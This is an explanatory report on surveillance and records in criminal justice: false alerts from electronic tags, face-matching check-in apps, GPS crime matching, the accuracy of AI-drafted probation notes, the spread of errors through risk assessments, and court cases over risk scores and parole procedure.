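*False alarms* (Chapman and Frazier, 2022) describes how alerts were handled in a tagging programme that the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, ran for people awaiting trial in and around Chicago. When a tag indicated that someone had left home, the alert went to a call centre in another state. Staff there could record a violation, phone the wearer, set off a siren on the tag or send sheriff's officers to the house. They could see the tag's data, but not whether the wearer was actually at home.

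More than 80 percent of the alerts were false positives, according to an analysis by a University of Chicago lab that supplied the sheriff with software. Staff dismissed some of them without disturbing anyone, but nobody knows how many because the call centre couldn't separate its calls to Cook County from its calls elsewhere.

Shannon Ross said that officers came to his home more than 20 times in a year and a half. One officer advised him to film himself in his room whenever the alarm went off. On another visit, Ross said, officers nearly arrested him before his girlfriend showed them the video. A court later found him not guilty of the gun charge. According to the public defender's office, at least three tags sounded an alarm while their wearers were standing in front of a judge.

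If officers believed an alert, they wrote a report, which prosecutors could use to ask a judge to jail the person. Tracey Harkins, a defence lawyer, said she had seen 30 to 40 people ordered back into custody because of such reports in about eight months. She sees the cases that go wrong, so her count doesn't show how often alerts lead to jail. She also recalled a judge saying that "GPS is the most reliable thing in the world" in a case where the sheriff's office had already admitted that the technology had failed.

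Officers in the US federal courts must investigate certain "key alerts" immediately, at any hour. If they conclude that someone awaiting trial broke a condition of release, the court can issue an arrest warrant. *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the courts' administrators did not fully collect data on what caused these alerts. The audit's recommendation to collect this data was still open in December 2025. The courts were introducing a new system that requires officers to record a cause, starting with alerts about tampering. Until the system covers every kind of alert, the federal courts can't calculate a false-alert rate.

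In one month in 2013, 21 US agencies logged 256,408 alarms for 26,343 people, or about ten each, according to Law Officer's *Some electronic monitoring alarms go unchecked*. With that many alarms, officers will miss some that matter, so false alerts endanger the public as well as the people who wear the tags. In March 2013 a man on parole in Colorado disabled his tag, and the authorities took six days to issue a warrant. By then he had killed two people, one of them the head of the state's prisons.

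In England and Wales, the monitoring company reports a problem to the person's probation officer by email or through an online portal. The officer can look at the map and ask the person for an explanation, although some officers told Yates and colleagues that they found the maps hard to interpret. A privacy assessment by the Greater London Authority for a London tagging scheme says the officer makes the decision and usually sends a series of warning letters before recall. This process is slower than Cook County's siren, but it is much safer for someone whose charger has broken.

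### Check-ins by phone

A check-in app replaces some appointments with a short video. Online check-ins for people on probation in England and Wales expanded nationwide in April 2026, according to the UK government. The person answers questions and records five seconds of video on a phone. Amazon's Rekognition software checks that the camera is filming a live person, then compares a still from the video with a photo on file, giving a pass or a fail.

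According to the official record, the Ministry of Justice's *Check-In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)*, a probation officer reviews every check-in, whatever the software finds, and a failed match prompts a closer look. This is milder than the "instant red alert" the UK government promised, in its press release announcing the pilot, if anyone tried to thwart the identity check. The design is sensible, since poor lighting probably causes more failed matches than impostors do.

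The ministry offers no formal appeal, because the software makes no decisions. The record's entry for "model performance" is just "N/A". But if officers review every video, the ministry could already count the software's mistakes, including by ethnic group. According to one part of the record, the ministry keeps the videos, but according to another, only still images remain after processing.

US immigration authorities have used a similar app, SmartLINK, since 2018. It checks faces and can track location. According to *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.* (Owens, Eiger and colleagues, 2025), ICE required about 160,000 people to use it in March 2025. Hankinson (2025) told Congress that roughly half the people monitored used their own phones and the others got phones that run only SmartLINK.

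In a 2016 pilot, 56 percent of face check-ins failed. ICE now says the system is 98.5 percent accurate and has been independently evaluated. If that means 1.5 percent of genuine check-ins fail, 160,000 people checking in once a week would produce about 2,400 failures a week. If each check-in were independent, a person would have a 54 percent chance of at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.985^52). In practice, people with old phones or bad lighting would have many failures and others would have none. A failed check-in can lead to stricter monitoring or detention, so it matters whether an ICE officer treats it as a technical fault.

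Owens and colleagues interviewed nine lawyers and organisers who had supported people on the app. They avoided interviewing the migrants themselves because of reports that ICE had targeted people who criticised it. Advocates mostly hear from people in difficulty, but some of the confusion they describe arises because three official documents differ on when the app collects a person's location.

### Matching tags with reported crimes

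In April 2021 the Ministry of Justice began putting GPS tags on most people leaving prison after a sentence of a year or more for burglary, theft or robbery. The project, called Acquisitive Crime, grew from six police areas to 19 that September and later included people with shorter sentences. The tag is compulsory and stays on for up to 12 months.

Police send the ministry details of newly reported crimes, and its Acquisitive Crime Mapping Tool, built by Airbus, searches for tags that were nearby. A tag matches if it recorded two consecutive positions within 100 metres of the crime during the period when the crime could have happened. That period can be as long as 12 hours, because people often discover a break-in only when they come home from work. A ministry caseworker checks each match and sends the police a "proximity alert". The radius was originally 150 metres, but it was reduced because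 too many alerts did not help the police.

Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, give the results up to December 2024.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Crimes searched | 1,204,761 |
| Automatic matches | 68,474 |
| Proximity alerts sent to police | 31,963 |
| Charges or summonses | 237 |
| Convictions | 163 |

About one alert in 135 led to a charge. The share of alerts that pointed to the right person may be higher, since police often can't prove who committed a burglary. But some of the 237 charges and summonses, which involved an estimated 138 people, would have gone ahead without the tag data. Some police forces also counted charges against people who were never in the project.

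Mistakes in the data caused both false matches and missed ones. Some police forces didn't adjust for British Summer Time, so the tool searched the wrong hour. Forces also used a different coordinate system from the tool's, which put crimes 50 to 400 metres from where they happened.

The ministry also tagged people it had no legal power to include. In early 2024, officials checked a random sample of 195 orders and found 12 invalid and 39 unclear. Fourteen of the orders linked to a charge involved people who should not have been in the project, and seven of those people had been convicted again by May.

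### How many innocent people would match?

Consider a hypothetical city of 200 square kilometres with 100 tagged people spread evenly across it. The tags have a position error of 10 metres, the search radius is 100 metres and none of the tagged people is a burglar. The expected number of innocent matches for each burglary is:

innocent matches = (tagged people / area of city) × area searched

If the police know the exact moment of the burglary, the area searched is a circle of 0.031 square kilometres (π × 0.1²), which gives 0.016 innocent matches, or about one for every 64 burglaries. If the burglary could have happened at any time in a 12-hour period, the search also matches people who walked through the circle during those hours. Someone who walks 2 kilometres through different streets passes within 100 metres of everything in a strip 200 metres wide. The strip and the circle together cover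 0.43 square kilometres, which gives 0.22 innocent matches, or more than one for every five burglaries.

| Tagged people | Exact time known | Any time in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 per burglary | 0.22 per burglary |
| 500 | 0.08 per burglary | 1.1 per burglary |

With 500 tagged people and a 12-hour window, police should expect an average of one innocent person to match each burglary. Returning to a 150-metre radius would raise that average to about 1.7.

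The position error hardly affects these numbers, because it moves about as many people into the circle as out of it. But it does limit what a match can prove, since a 10-metre error can place a man who is in his own kitchen inside the house next door.

The example is too simple in two ways. First, the real tool's rule about consecutive positions excludes many people who drive past. The tool produced 5.7 matches per 100 crimes, which is between the two figures for 100 tagged people. Second, real people aren't spread evenly. A man who lives on a street with frequent burglaries will match repeatedly just by being at home.

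Location data can also clear people. One police officer told Yates and colleagues about a suspect who said he was on a tag, which let police rule him out very quickly. People on probation also valued this use of the data. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that the project may have prevented about 16,000 arrests for theft and robbery by March 2024, but that is hard to believe, because it would mean nearly five arrests avoided for each of the roughly 3,360 completed orders it covers. They compared arrest trends in areas with and without the project, starting from a year distorted by the pandemic, and they advise caution.

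Location data collected for supervision can also be used for other purposes. In 2023 and 2024 police made 607 requests for data beyond the routine searches and got the data in 462 cases. In a complaint about the tagging of migrants in the UK, Privacy International says the Home Office planned to use their location histories when deciding whether they had a right to stay on family or private life grounds. People who accept a tag to get out of detention may not expect the data to be used as evidence about their family or private life.

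### Whether monitoring reduces reoffending

The best evidence in favour of tags comes from studies that compare them with prison. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky's *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013) studied the province of Buenos Aires, where judges were assigned largely by chance and some used tags much more than others. Being on a tag instead of in prison reduced later rearrests by 11 to 16 percentage points. Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn's *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (2022) used a similar method in New South Wales and found that tags reduced reoffending within two years by 16 points among people convicted of nonviolent offences. Both designs are strong, but neither can show how much of the reduction came from the tag itself and how much from avoiding the harm of prison.

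Results are less consistent when monitoring is compared with ordinary supervision. Jyoti Belur and colleagues combined 18 studies, only two of them randomised, in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders* (2020). For GPS tags, the odds ratio was 1.17, where a number above 1 favours monitoring, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.75. If 40 percent of people would reoffend without a tag, that interval is consistent with 28 to 46 percent reoffending with one. Results were clearly better for people convicted of sexual offences (2.41) and for monitoring used instead of prison (1.41).

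Later studies also disagree. In New Zealand, Hawkes, Sellbom and Gilmour's *Under surveillance* (2023) found that the odds of violent reoffending were about half as high for men on GPS tags after prison as for similar men monitored in other ways. In one American state, Bouffard and Butler's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Electronic Monitoring with Probationers* (2024) found that people on GPS tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete probation than people without tags. The tags may have exposed more violations, or added rules that people then broke. Courts may also have tagged the people they expected to fail.

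The English burglary project had better results. Sinclair and McAlonan report that 26.2 percent of 500 tagged men reoffended within a year, compared with 33.2 percent of 1,208 similar men released in areas without the project. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 12 percentage points. The analysts matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, so an unrecorded difference could explain part of the gap. They also left out men who were tagged more than two weeks after release, often because those men were homeless. Homeless men are more likely to reoffend, so excluding them could make tagging look more effective than it was if the comparison group still included them.

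Tagging had no detectable effect on recall to prison, with about 62 percent of people recalled in each group. Probation staff spent an estimated 140,000 hours on tagging, mostly looking at location data. That is roughly 117 hours for each of the 1,200 reoffences the project may have prevented, most of which were thefts and other less serious crimes.

The prisons minister, James Timpson, said the evidence clearly shows that tagging works, according to Solicitors Journal's *GPS tags lead to crime reduction*. Crime matching has led to few convictions, which the article treats as a sign of deterrence, but police solve so few burglaries that convictions would be rare even if the tags deterred nobody.

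The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) is more cautious. It finds "mixed evidence" on whether technologies such as electronic monitoring change behaviour, and says results depend heavily on context. The experts it summarises thought technology worked best when it supported the relationship between probation staff and the people they supervise. They met in October 2024, before the burglary evaluation was published, so their view doesn't reflect the most relevant British result. Even so, one promising study of men convicted of theft and robbery is a weak basis for tagging everyone else.

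### Instead of custody, or in addition to freedom

Supporters of monitoring compare it with prison, while critics compare it with release without a tag, and either comparison can be right depending on the person. In England and Wales, Home Detention Curfew lets some prisoners leave early if they wear a tag at night, so for them the tag replaces time in prison. Most of the men in the burglary project were due for release anyway, so for them the tag was an extra restriction. At sentencing, tags can't be replacing much prison time, since only 3 percent of people serving court orders had one in mid-2025, according to *Electronic Monitoring* (Gormley and Hamilton, 2025).

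*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Roman Rivera, 2023) compared monitoring before trial in Cook County with both jail and release without monitoring. Monitoring allowed more low-level misconduct than jail but led to better case outcomes and reduced the cost of later crime. It was unclear whether monitoring prevented enough serious crime to be worth using instead of simple release.

ICE's app costs about $4 a day and detention about $150, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns*. The app would therefore pay for itself if even one in 37 users would otherwise be in detention for the same length of time. But ICE could not have detained most users. At the peak in late 2022, it monitored about 375,000 people, according to Kocher in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*, while Congress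 was paying for roughly a tenth as many detention places.

ICE says monitoring gets people to court. It reports that 95 percent of monitored people attended their final hearings, compared with 83 percent of migrants generally in an older study. The same study found that 96 percent of people with lawyers attended all their hearings. Neither comparison is fair, because ICE chooses whom to monitor and people with good cases find lawyers more easily. GAO said in 2022 that ICE's compliance figures were misleadingly positive.

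Owens and colleagues concluded that ICE should stop using the app. In a June 2025 memo, ICE told staff to move people from the app to ankle monitors "whenever possible". The number of people wearing the monitors rose from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000 by August 2026, according to Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*. Total enrolment barely changed, so ICE was mostly moving people it already supervised to stricter monitoring. The Department of Homeland Security says ankle monitors are more accurate than the app. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit say the monitors cause pain, swelling and scarring, and that the stigma makes it hard to keep a job.

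BI, which supplies both the app and the ankle monitors, belongs to GEO Group, the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. GEO therefore earns money whether ICE detains people or tags them. Its chief executive told investors that the app is "far less expensive" than the ankle monitors.

An agency could learn how often tags replace custody by having officers write down, before ordering a tag, what they would do if none were available. Some would write "detain" to justify the order, but the agency could easily check the answers against what officers did in any office that ran out of tags for a month.

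## How errors enter a person's file and who can correct them

Risk scores, security categories, recall decisions and parole reports depend on a person's file, and much of that file is notes that staff made after talking to the person. In England and Wales, software now writes the first draft of many of those notes. Justice Transcribe, the Ministry of Justice's in-house tool, turns a meeting between a probation officer and a person under supervision into a transcript and a structured summary. According to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the tool has reached more than 12,000 probation officers, and staff used it to summarise over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026.

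Total use grew from 150,000 meetings in mid-February to 1.2 million at the end of July, according to the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) and its August edition. Over the next few weeks, staff summarised roughly 9,000 meetings each working day. If only one summary in 1,000 contained a damaging mistake that the officer missed, about nine false entries would go into people's files each working day.

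### How a summary goes wrong

A tool like this first uses speech recognition to produce a transcript and mark who said what. A language model then writes the summary one word at a time, choosing words that are likely given the transcript and the patterns it learned from other text. The summary is usually accurate, but an inaccurate one reads just as smoothly.

Suppose a man tells his officer that his brother is using drugs again, that he has been sleeping at the brother's flat because the hostel is full, and that he has told the brother to keep the drugs away from him. The software's summary might say only that he is staying with a drug user, which is true but leaves out everything in his favour. Or the software might confuse him with his brother and record that he is using drugs again himself. It might also add that he agreed to see a drug counsellor, because notes of such meetings often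 end that way. His file could later show that he missed the appointment, even though nobody had made one.

Nott writes in *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public* that Axon's Draft One, the report-writing software used by police in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, and that the department blamed a film playing in the background. This misattribution was obvious, but it would have been much harder to spot if the film had been a crime drama.

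AI summaries can also omit details more often for one group than another. Sam Rickman at the London School of Economics led a study in which language models summarised real case notes about 617 people receiving social care, with each person described once as a man and once as a woman. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in the summaries about men. Google's Gemma model showed the largest differences, while Meta's Llama 3 showed none of note. Both models are now old, but a probation service could repeat this inexpensive test on its own tool, varying sex, ethnicity or type of offence.

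### What officers check, and what anyone has measured

The Ministry of Justice says that staff in a courts pilot of the same tool "review and refine" the draft notes before using them in a pre-sentence report, which advises a judge on the sentence. A department normally uses an official transparency record to explain how staff oversee an algorithm, but the record for the probation version was still pending when the ministry published the explorer.

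A thorough check would take more time than the tool saves. The ministry assumes that the tool saves about 10 minutes per meeting, or 200,000 hours for 1.2 million meetings, and says this estimate ignores differences in the quality of the summaries. Replaying a half-hour meeting to check the summary would take an officer three times as long as the tool had saved her. She will probably rely on memory instead. That should catch most invented statements if she reads the summary straight away, but is a poor way to catch omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

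The software could make checking quicker by linking each sentence of the summary to the moment in the recording it came from, so that the officer could replay only the parts that might count against the person on probation. She could also read the summary aloud to him before the meeting ends. He is the only other witness to what was said, and he wouldn't need to be able to read to check it this way.

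The published results mostly cover speed and satisfaction, and none of the figures cited here measures how often a summary was wrong. In the probation pilot, note-taking time fell by 75 percent and staff rated the tool 4.5 out of 5, according to the Ministry of Justice. *Probation* (Richards, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, describes the early evaluations as positive but gives no figures. In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) cite a later reported time saving of 50 percent. They also question whether taking fewer notes helps officers build better relationships, since taking notes by hand may be part of how some officers engage with people.

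Social workers use similar AI transcription tools, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 of them from 17 councils. They were enthusiastic, and many said the tools saved them time. But the institute found councils' approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, and said that nobody was fully assessing risks such as bias and invented text. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026) notes another finding, with clear parallels in probation, that social workers took full responsibility for what the tools produced but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what a human check should involve. Interviews can't show how often the tools make mistakes. *Scribe and Prejudice* argues that the tools could give social workers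 considerably more time with people, but only with proper testing, regulation and guidance.

The courts set a higher standard for transcripts. Freer (2024), in *Law Reporting*, told Parliament that trial transcripts had to be 99.5 percent accurate and that software alone couldn't yet reliably achieve this. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* reports that the courts service has since said it will define what weight AI transcripts carry as evidence before it expands their use. Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* reports that it has also promised a process for people to challenge and correct errors. There should be a similar process for probation notes, because a person can be sent back to prison on the basis of one.

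Nobody yet knows whether Justice Transcribe has made the files more or less accurate. Officers' own notes contain mistakes too, and an officer writing up her sixth meeting of the day may leave out more than the software would. The ministry could find out by having officers write their own notes of a few hundred recorded meetings and asking someone else to compare those notes and the software's with the recordings.

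### How one entry spreads

OASys, the assessment system in England and Wales, had these problems long before anyone used AI to write notes. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in a single week in January 2025, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. People in prison told the group that their assessments listed the wrong offence, too many offences or facts about a co-defendant. Several Black and minority ethnic people said assessors had given them a gang label without evidence. One man said he got his label later, because of the people he associated with in prison. The group collected these accounts from people with a grievance, so they show what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are.

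Suppose an officer records a co-defendant's robbery conviction in another man's file by mistake. The next officer to update the assessment starts from the old one and leaves the robbery in. The extra conviction raises the man's risk score. If the 18-year-old in the earlier worked example had three sanctions on record, one false addition would raise his score from 56 to 63 percent. A prison manager sees the robbery and the score and puts the man in a higher security category. The conviction, score and category eventually go into his parole dossier, the bundle of reports that the Parole Board reads before it decides.

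By then the board may find the robbery in an OASys assessment, a prison report and a probation report. Two of the three writers copied it from the first, but the board could reasonably conclude that all three had confirmed it. A man serving a life sentence compared the process to a snowball rolling downhill and said he had become "a construct of their imagination". Bradley Read argues in the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026) that parole dossiers can shape how people see themselves and weaken their sense of control over their lives.

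Newer software makes old entries easier to find. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe an AI search function in the probation service's case management system that finds notes with a similar meaning to the search terms, even if the wording or spelling differs. This helps an officer who needs to find a warning about domestic violence in hundreds of pages. It can also bring up a false remark from six years ago, which nobody would otherwise have read again, at the top of the results.

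Errors can also enter earlier in the process. A recent review of the criminal courts recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. The probation officer who writes a pre-sentence report may then have only the summary. If her own software condenses it further, either summary could omit a detail before the judge sees the report.

### Why people stop being candid

Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs an organisation that helps people with experience of the justice system find work in technology, told Statewatch that other prisoners had warned him about OASys. They said that if he talked too freely about his problems, he could lose privileges and reduce his chances of parole.

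The advice to keep quiet was sensible, since an admission that gets someone treatment can also raise their risk score. But if enough people follow it, the records become less accurate for everyone, including those who have nothing to hide.

Suppose 50 of 100 people on probation have a drug problem. Of those 50, 30 will reoffend, as will 15 of the other 50. If everyone tells the truth, the records show reoffending rates of 60 percent with a drug problem and 30 percent without. Now suppose half of those with a drug problem hide it. The group recorded as having no problem grows to 75 people, of whom 30 will reoffend, or 40 percent. A score based on these records gives 40 percent instead of 60 to the people who hid their problem, and 40 percent instead of 30 to those who truthfully said they had none.

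Recording every meeting may give people under supervision more reason to keep quiet. An officer taking notes can decide that one bad weekend isn't worth writing down, but a transcript includes it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also warn that people will trust their officers less if police or immigration authorities can reuse what they say.

Institutions can't promise to keep everything confidential. If a man says he is thinking of hurting his former partner, the officer has to record it and act. But institutions could promise that an admission of drug use, made in order to get help, will not by itself count against someone in a parole report. People would believe this only if they saw others admit to a problem and still get parole. A recording can protect a person whose officer misreports him, if he can get access to it.

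### Finding out what the file contains

People can't dispute an entry they don't know exists. Narenthiran said that people are often unaware of what staff have written about them, or get no real chance to respond before the assessment is final. Even those who see the assessment may not know that software drafted the notes behind it. It would take almost no effort to begin each note with a statement that software wrote the first draft and the name of the officer who checked it.

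The next step is to see the data. UK data protection law lets people in custody request their records free of charge, and the institution normally has a month to reply. It can withhold material to protect other people or prevent crime, and this often includes the intelligence reports behind a gang label. Many replies have taken longer than a month, and in January 2022 the UK's data protection regulator ordered the Ministry of Justice to clear several thousand overdue requests. In the United States, rights vary by state, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons has exempted its central prisoner files from the access and correction rules of the Privacy Act, the main federal law on government records.

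Someone outside custody can make a request with an email and a scan of some identification, but someone in custody usually needs paper, the right address and help to write the letter. They usually also need help to read the reply, which may run to hundreds of pages. Official assessments in England have found that more than half of the people tested in prison read below the level expected of an 11-year-old. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana man who lost his parole hearing because of his risk score, can't read at all. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues add that people with poor English, cognitive impairments or little experience of computers will find AI systems especially hard to challenge.

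### Asking for a change

A wrongly recorded conviction should be the easiest error to fix, because a court record can prove the mistake. A gang label is much harder to correct because it is usually an officer's opinion, and the law can treat a record of an opinion as accurate even if the opinion is mistaken, as long as the officer really held it. The person labelled can ask for the evidence behind the label and for a note of his disagreement, but the label may well stay.

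A prisoner's request to correct his file often goes to the staff who made the entry, or to their colleagues, and they also decide about his privileges and his next report. One man told Statewatch that after he challenged a higher risk score, staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct in custody that resembles the original offending. If his account is right, staff treated his complaint as evidence for the score he was disputing. Narenthiran said that staff frequently dismiss concerns unless the person has strong legal support. Legal aid in England and Wales generally covers parole hearings for people poor enough to qualify, but not an ordinary dispute about an OASys entry.

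If the prison or probation service refuses to correct a file, the person can complain to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, but only after using the internal complaints process, and the ombudsman can only make recommendations. A person refused parole has 21 days to ask the Parole Board to reconsider, on the grounds that the decision was irrational, procedurally unfair or wrong in law. Since a data request takes a month, anyone who requests the underlying records only after the refusal will probably get them too late.

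Going to court costs more. Two Tennessee men who challenged a parole risk score faced fees of $402 to file the case and $605 to appeal, according to the docket published with Takhar's case summary, *Thomas v. Montgomery* (2023). A prisoner earning 50 cents an hour, more than many American prison jobs pay, would have to work full-time for about a year to cover both fees. Federal law lets prisoners without money pay in instalments, but they still owe the full amount.

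### Loomis, Ewert and secret formulas

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns Eric Loomis. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested him in 2013 and linked him to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge, who had seen a COMPAS report that rated Loomis high-risk, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its developer kept the formula as a trade secret.

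In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence and they have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must now carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the sentence stood. The warnings are better than nothing, but a judge who reads them still doesn't know how much to discount the score.

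The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the answers that went into his score. Glenn Rodríguez checked his in New York, according to *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler. The parole board refused him in 2016 despite an excellent prison record, and he found that an evaluator had answered one of the COMPAS questions about him incorrectly. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much the wrong answer had raised his score. He also couldn't get the score corrected, and the mistake was still in place when the board released him the following year. If the formula had been published, as the English one is, his lawyer could have worked out the effect in a few minutes.

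Trade secrecy also affects staff. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that intellectual property rights can prevent full disclosure of a supplier's system, so officers may have to defend outputs they can't explain. A supplier has a legitimate interest in keeping its formula from competitors, but a court can protect that interest and still let the person's expert examine the formula, by ordering the expert not to reveal it.

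In Canada's leading case, *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected that the prison service assessed him with five psychological and risk tests that nobody had shown to be reliable for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the service had broken the law. A statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate, and the court held that test scores count as information. The court declared that the service had failed in this duty, but it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and didn't order his release or ban the tests.

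The Canadian approach has a big advantage. Ewert could succeed by showing that the service had known of the concern for years and done too little to investigate it, without having to prove that the tests were wrong about him or that an accurate test would have led to his release.

### The Tennessee parole case

In Tennessee, prison staff assess each person every year with a computer questionnaire called STRONG-R, which produces a rating of low, moderate or high risk. Carvin Thomas and Terrell Lawrence sued the parole board in November 2023 on behalf of everyone in Tennessee eligible for a parole hearing. The courts dismissed the case without testing the facts, so what follows is the two men's account.

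Assessments had rated Thomas low or moderate for years. In 2022 he moved to another prison, where a new assessment rated him high. The detailed results recorded that he had been in a mental asylum, had offended because he stopped taking psychiatric medication and had become addicted to drugs in the previous six months. He had never had a psychiatric diagnosis and had been sober for years. When he asked for a new assessment, the prison instead audited the one he disputed, and the counsellor who had carried it out warned him to stop asking or things might get "worse".

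Before Thomas's hearing in May 2023, one of his supporters sent the board a letter listing about a dozen errors. At the hearing, the hearing officer said the audit had confirmed the high rating. No witness vouched for the assessment, and the board refused to let Thomas summon the officer who had entered the data, according to *Tennessee Board of Parole Uses ‘Unreliable’ Computer Program to Deny Inmates Parole*, a summary of the complaint. The board denied him parole.

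Lawrence's rating rose from low to high in 2022, although his behaviour had not changed. The board refused him parole and advised him to complete a course he had already completed. His rating returned to low after a new assessment, then became moderate after a counsellor entered more data.

According to the complaint, some employees answered the questions themselves without asking the prisoner. If so, a better formula wouldn't have helped, because the answers entered into it were already false. An audit that checked only whether staff had followed the procedure might not have helped either.

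A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2025. Writing for the court in *Thomas v. Montgomery*, Cole (2025) explained that the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure only to someone who stands to lose life, liberty or property. A prisoner has a protected interest in parole only if state law entitles him to expect it, for example by saying that the board "shall" release anyone who meets certain conditions. Under Tennessee's law, such a person "may be paroled". The court therefore did not decide whether STRONG-R was accurate. But it said that the men had identified serious issues, and that having no chance to address the errors could deny them due process if they had a protected interest.

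In *Brief in Opposition*, Skrmetti, Rice and colleagues (2026) defend the ruling on Tennessee's behalf. They urged the US Supreme Court not to take the case, arguing that the Court had settled the point nearly 40 years ago and had turned down similar petitions since. The rule is at least clear, and it lets a legislature grant prisoners a right to parole. Tennessee has gone some way towards that with a law that presumes the parole board will release people convicted of the state's two lowest classes of nonviolent felony.

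The rule gives prisoners the least protection where a parole board has the most freedom. If board members choose to follow a computer rating, nobody has to show that the rating is right. Louisiana's law, which bars parole for anyone without a low score, would probably give prisoners no more protection under this test, because it can require the board to refuse parole but never to grant it. The Tennessee court left open the possibility that a board's regular practice might create a right even if the statute doesn't, but Thomas and Lawrence hadn't developed that argument.

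### Arkansas and the minimum for revocation

American law protects people much better once they are on parole than when they are seeking it. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't revoke parole without written notice of the alleged violation, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, a neutral decision maker and written reasons. The Court later explained the difference by distinguishing losing freedom from being refused it. A false entry can keep someone in prison for an extra year or send them back for one, but they have a right to dispute it only if the state uses it to revoke parole.

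A case in Arkansas shows how little of this protection may exist in practice. It concerns the kind of hearing at which someone would dispute a false tag alert or a mistaken meeting note, though it doesn't involve AI. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas says that three hearing officers cover the whole state. One of them, Brandon Mills, testified that in two years he had never appointed a lawyer and wasn't sure how he would do it. If someone asked for a lawyer, he usually offered time to hire one and didn't mention that the state might provide one.

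NeDraya McGowan asked to be considered for an appointed lawyer. A supervision officer other than his own brought him the form and said she had never seen it before. Five days later, an officer not assigned to his case read him the refusal from a phone and gave him no copy. The state had emailed its decisions on such requests to supervision officers without telling them to pass the decisions on. One man said in January 2026 that he still had no paperwork from a revocation hearing in May 2024. People in Arkansas can appeal a revocation in writing, but this is hard to do without knowing the reasons for the decision.

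On 27 February 2026 the court ordered the state to change these practices while the case continues. ACLU of Arkansas' *Federal Court Grants Class Certification and Blocks Unconstitutional Arkansas Parole Revocation Practices*, a statement from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, lists the new requirements. The state must hold a preliminary hearing, tell people they can request a lawyer, give written reasons for refusing one, and explain in writing the evidence behind any revocation. If it knows that a person has a disability, it must also ask what help they need.

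The plaintiffs wanted the state to disclose its evidence five days before a revocation hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Davis v. Hamlet*, but the judge refused. Someone could therefore see a map of his supposed movements for the first time at the hearing and have no time to find out whether the tag was faulty. In April the judge clarified that the state may take up to ten days after an arrest to hold the preliminary hearing, and that people may still waive their hearings if they do so knowingly and voluntarily. The state has appealed, and the appeals court had not ruled by September 2026.

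### Who pays for a mistake

Even someone who proves an error may get no compensation. American courts generally give parole board members absolute immunity from damages for their decisions to grant, deny or revoke parole, so that fear of being sued doesn't influence those decisions. Other officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. For a new kind of software, there may be no earlier case. If judges dismiss the first claims for that reason without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, the next claimant will also have no precedent to rely on.

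Michael Hester sued a Tennessee county and several officials, alleging that they had used an invalid warrant to block his release on parole. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his constitutional claims in December 2025. The case raised both qualified immunity and whether he had any right to parole. States are also largely immune from damages in federal court, which is why lawsuits like the one over STRONG-R ask for a change in practice. That would help people at future hearings, but if the board was wrong about Thomas, it wouldn't compensate him for the time he spent in prison.

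Suing the supplier is difficult too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a pretrial risk score after a New Jersey court released a man who was later accused of murdering her son. A federal appeals court held that the score wasn't a product under the state's product liability law, so she couldn't sue over it as she could over a defective car. The ruling isn't binding precedent and concerned one state's law, but the same argument could block a claim by someone wrongly kept in jail because of a score.

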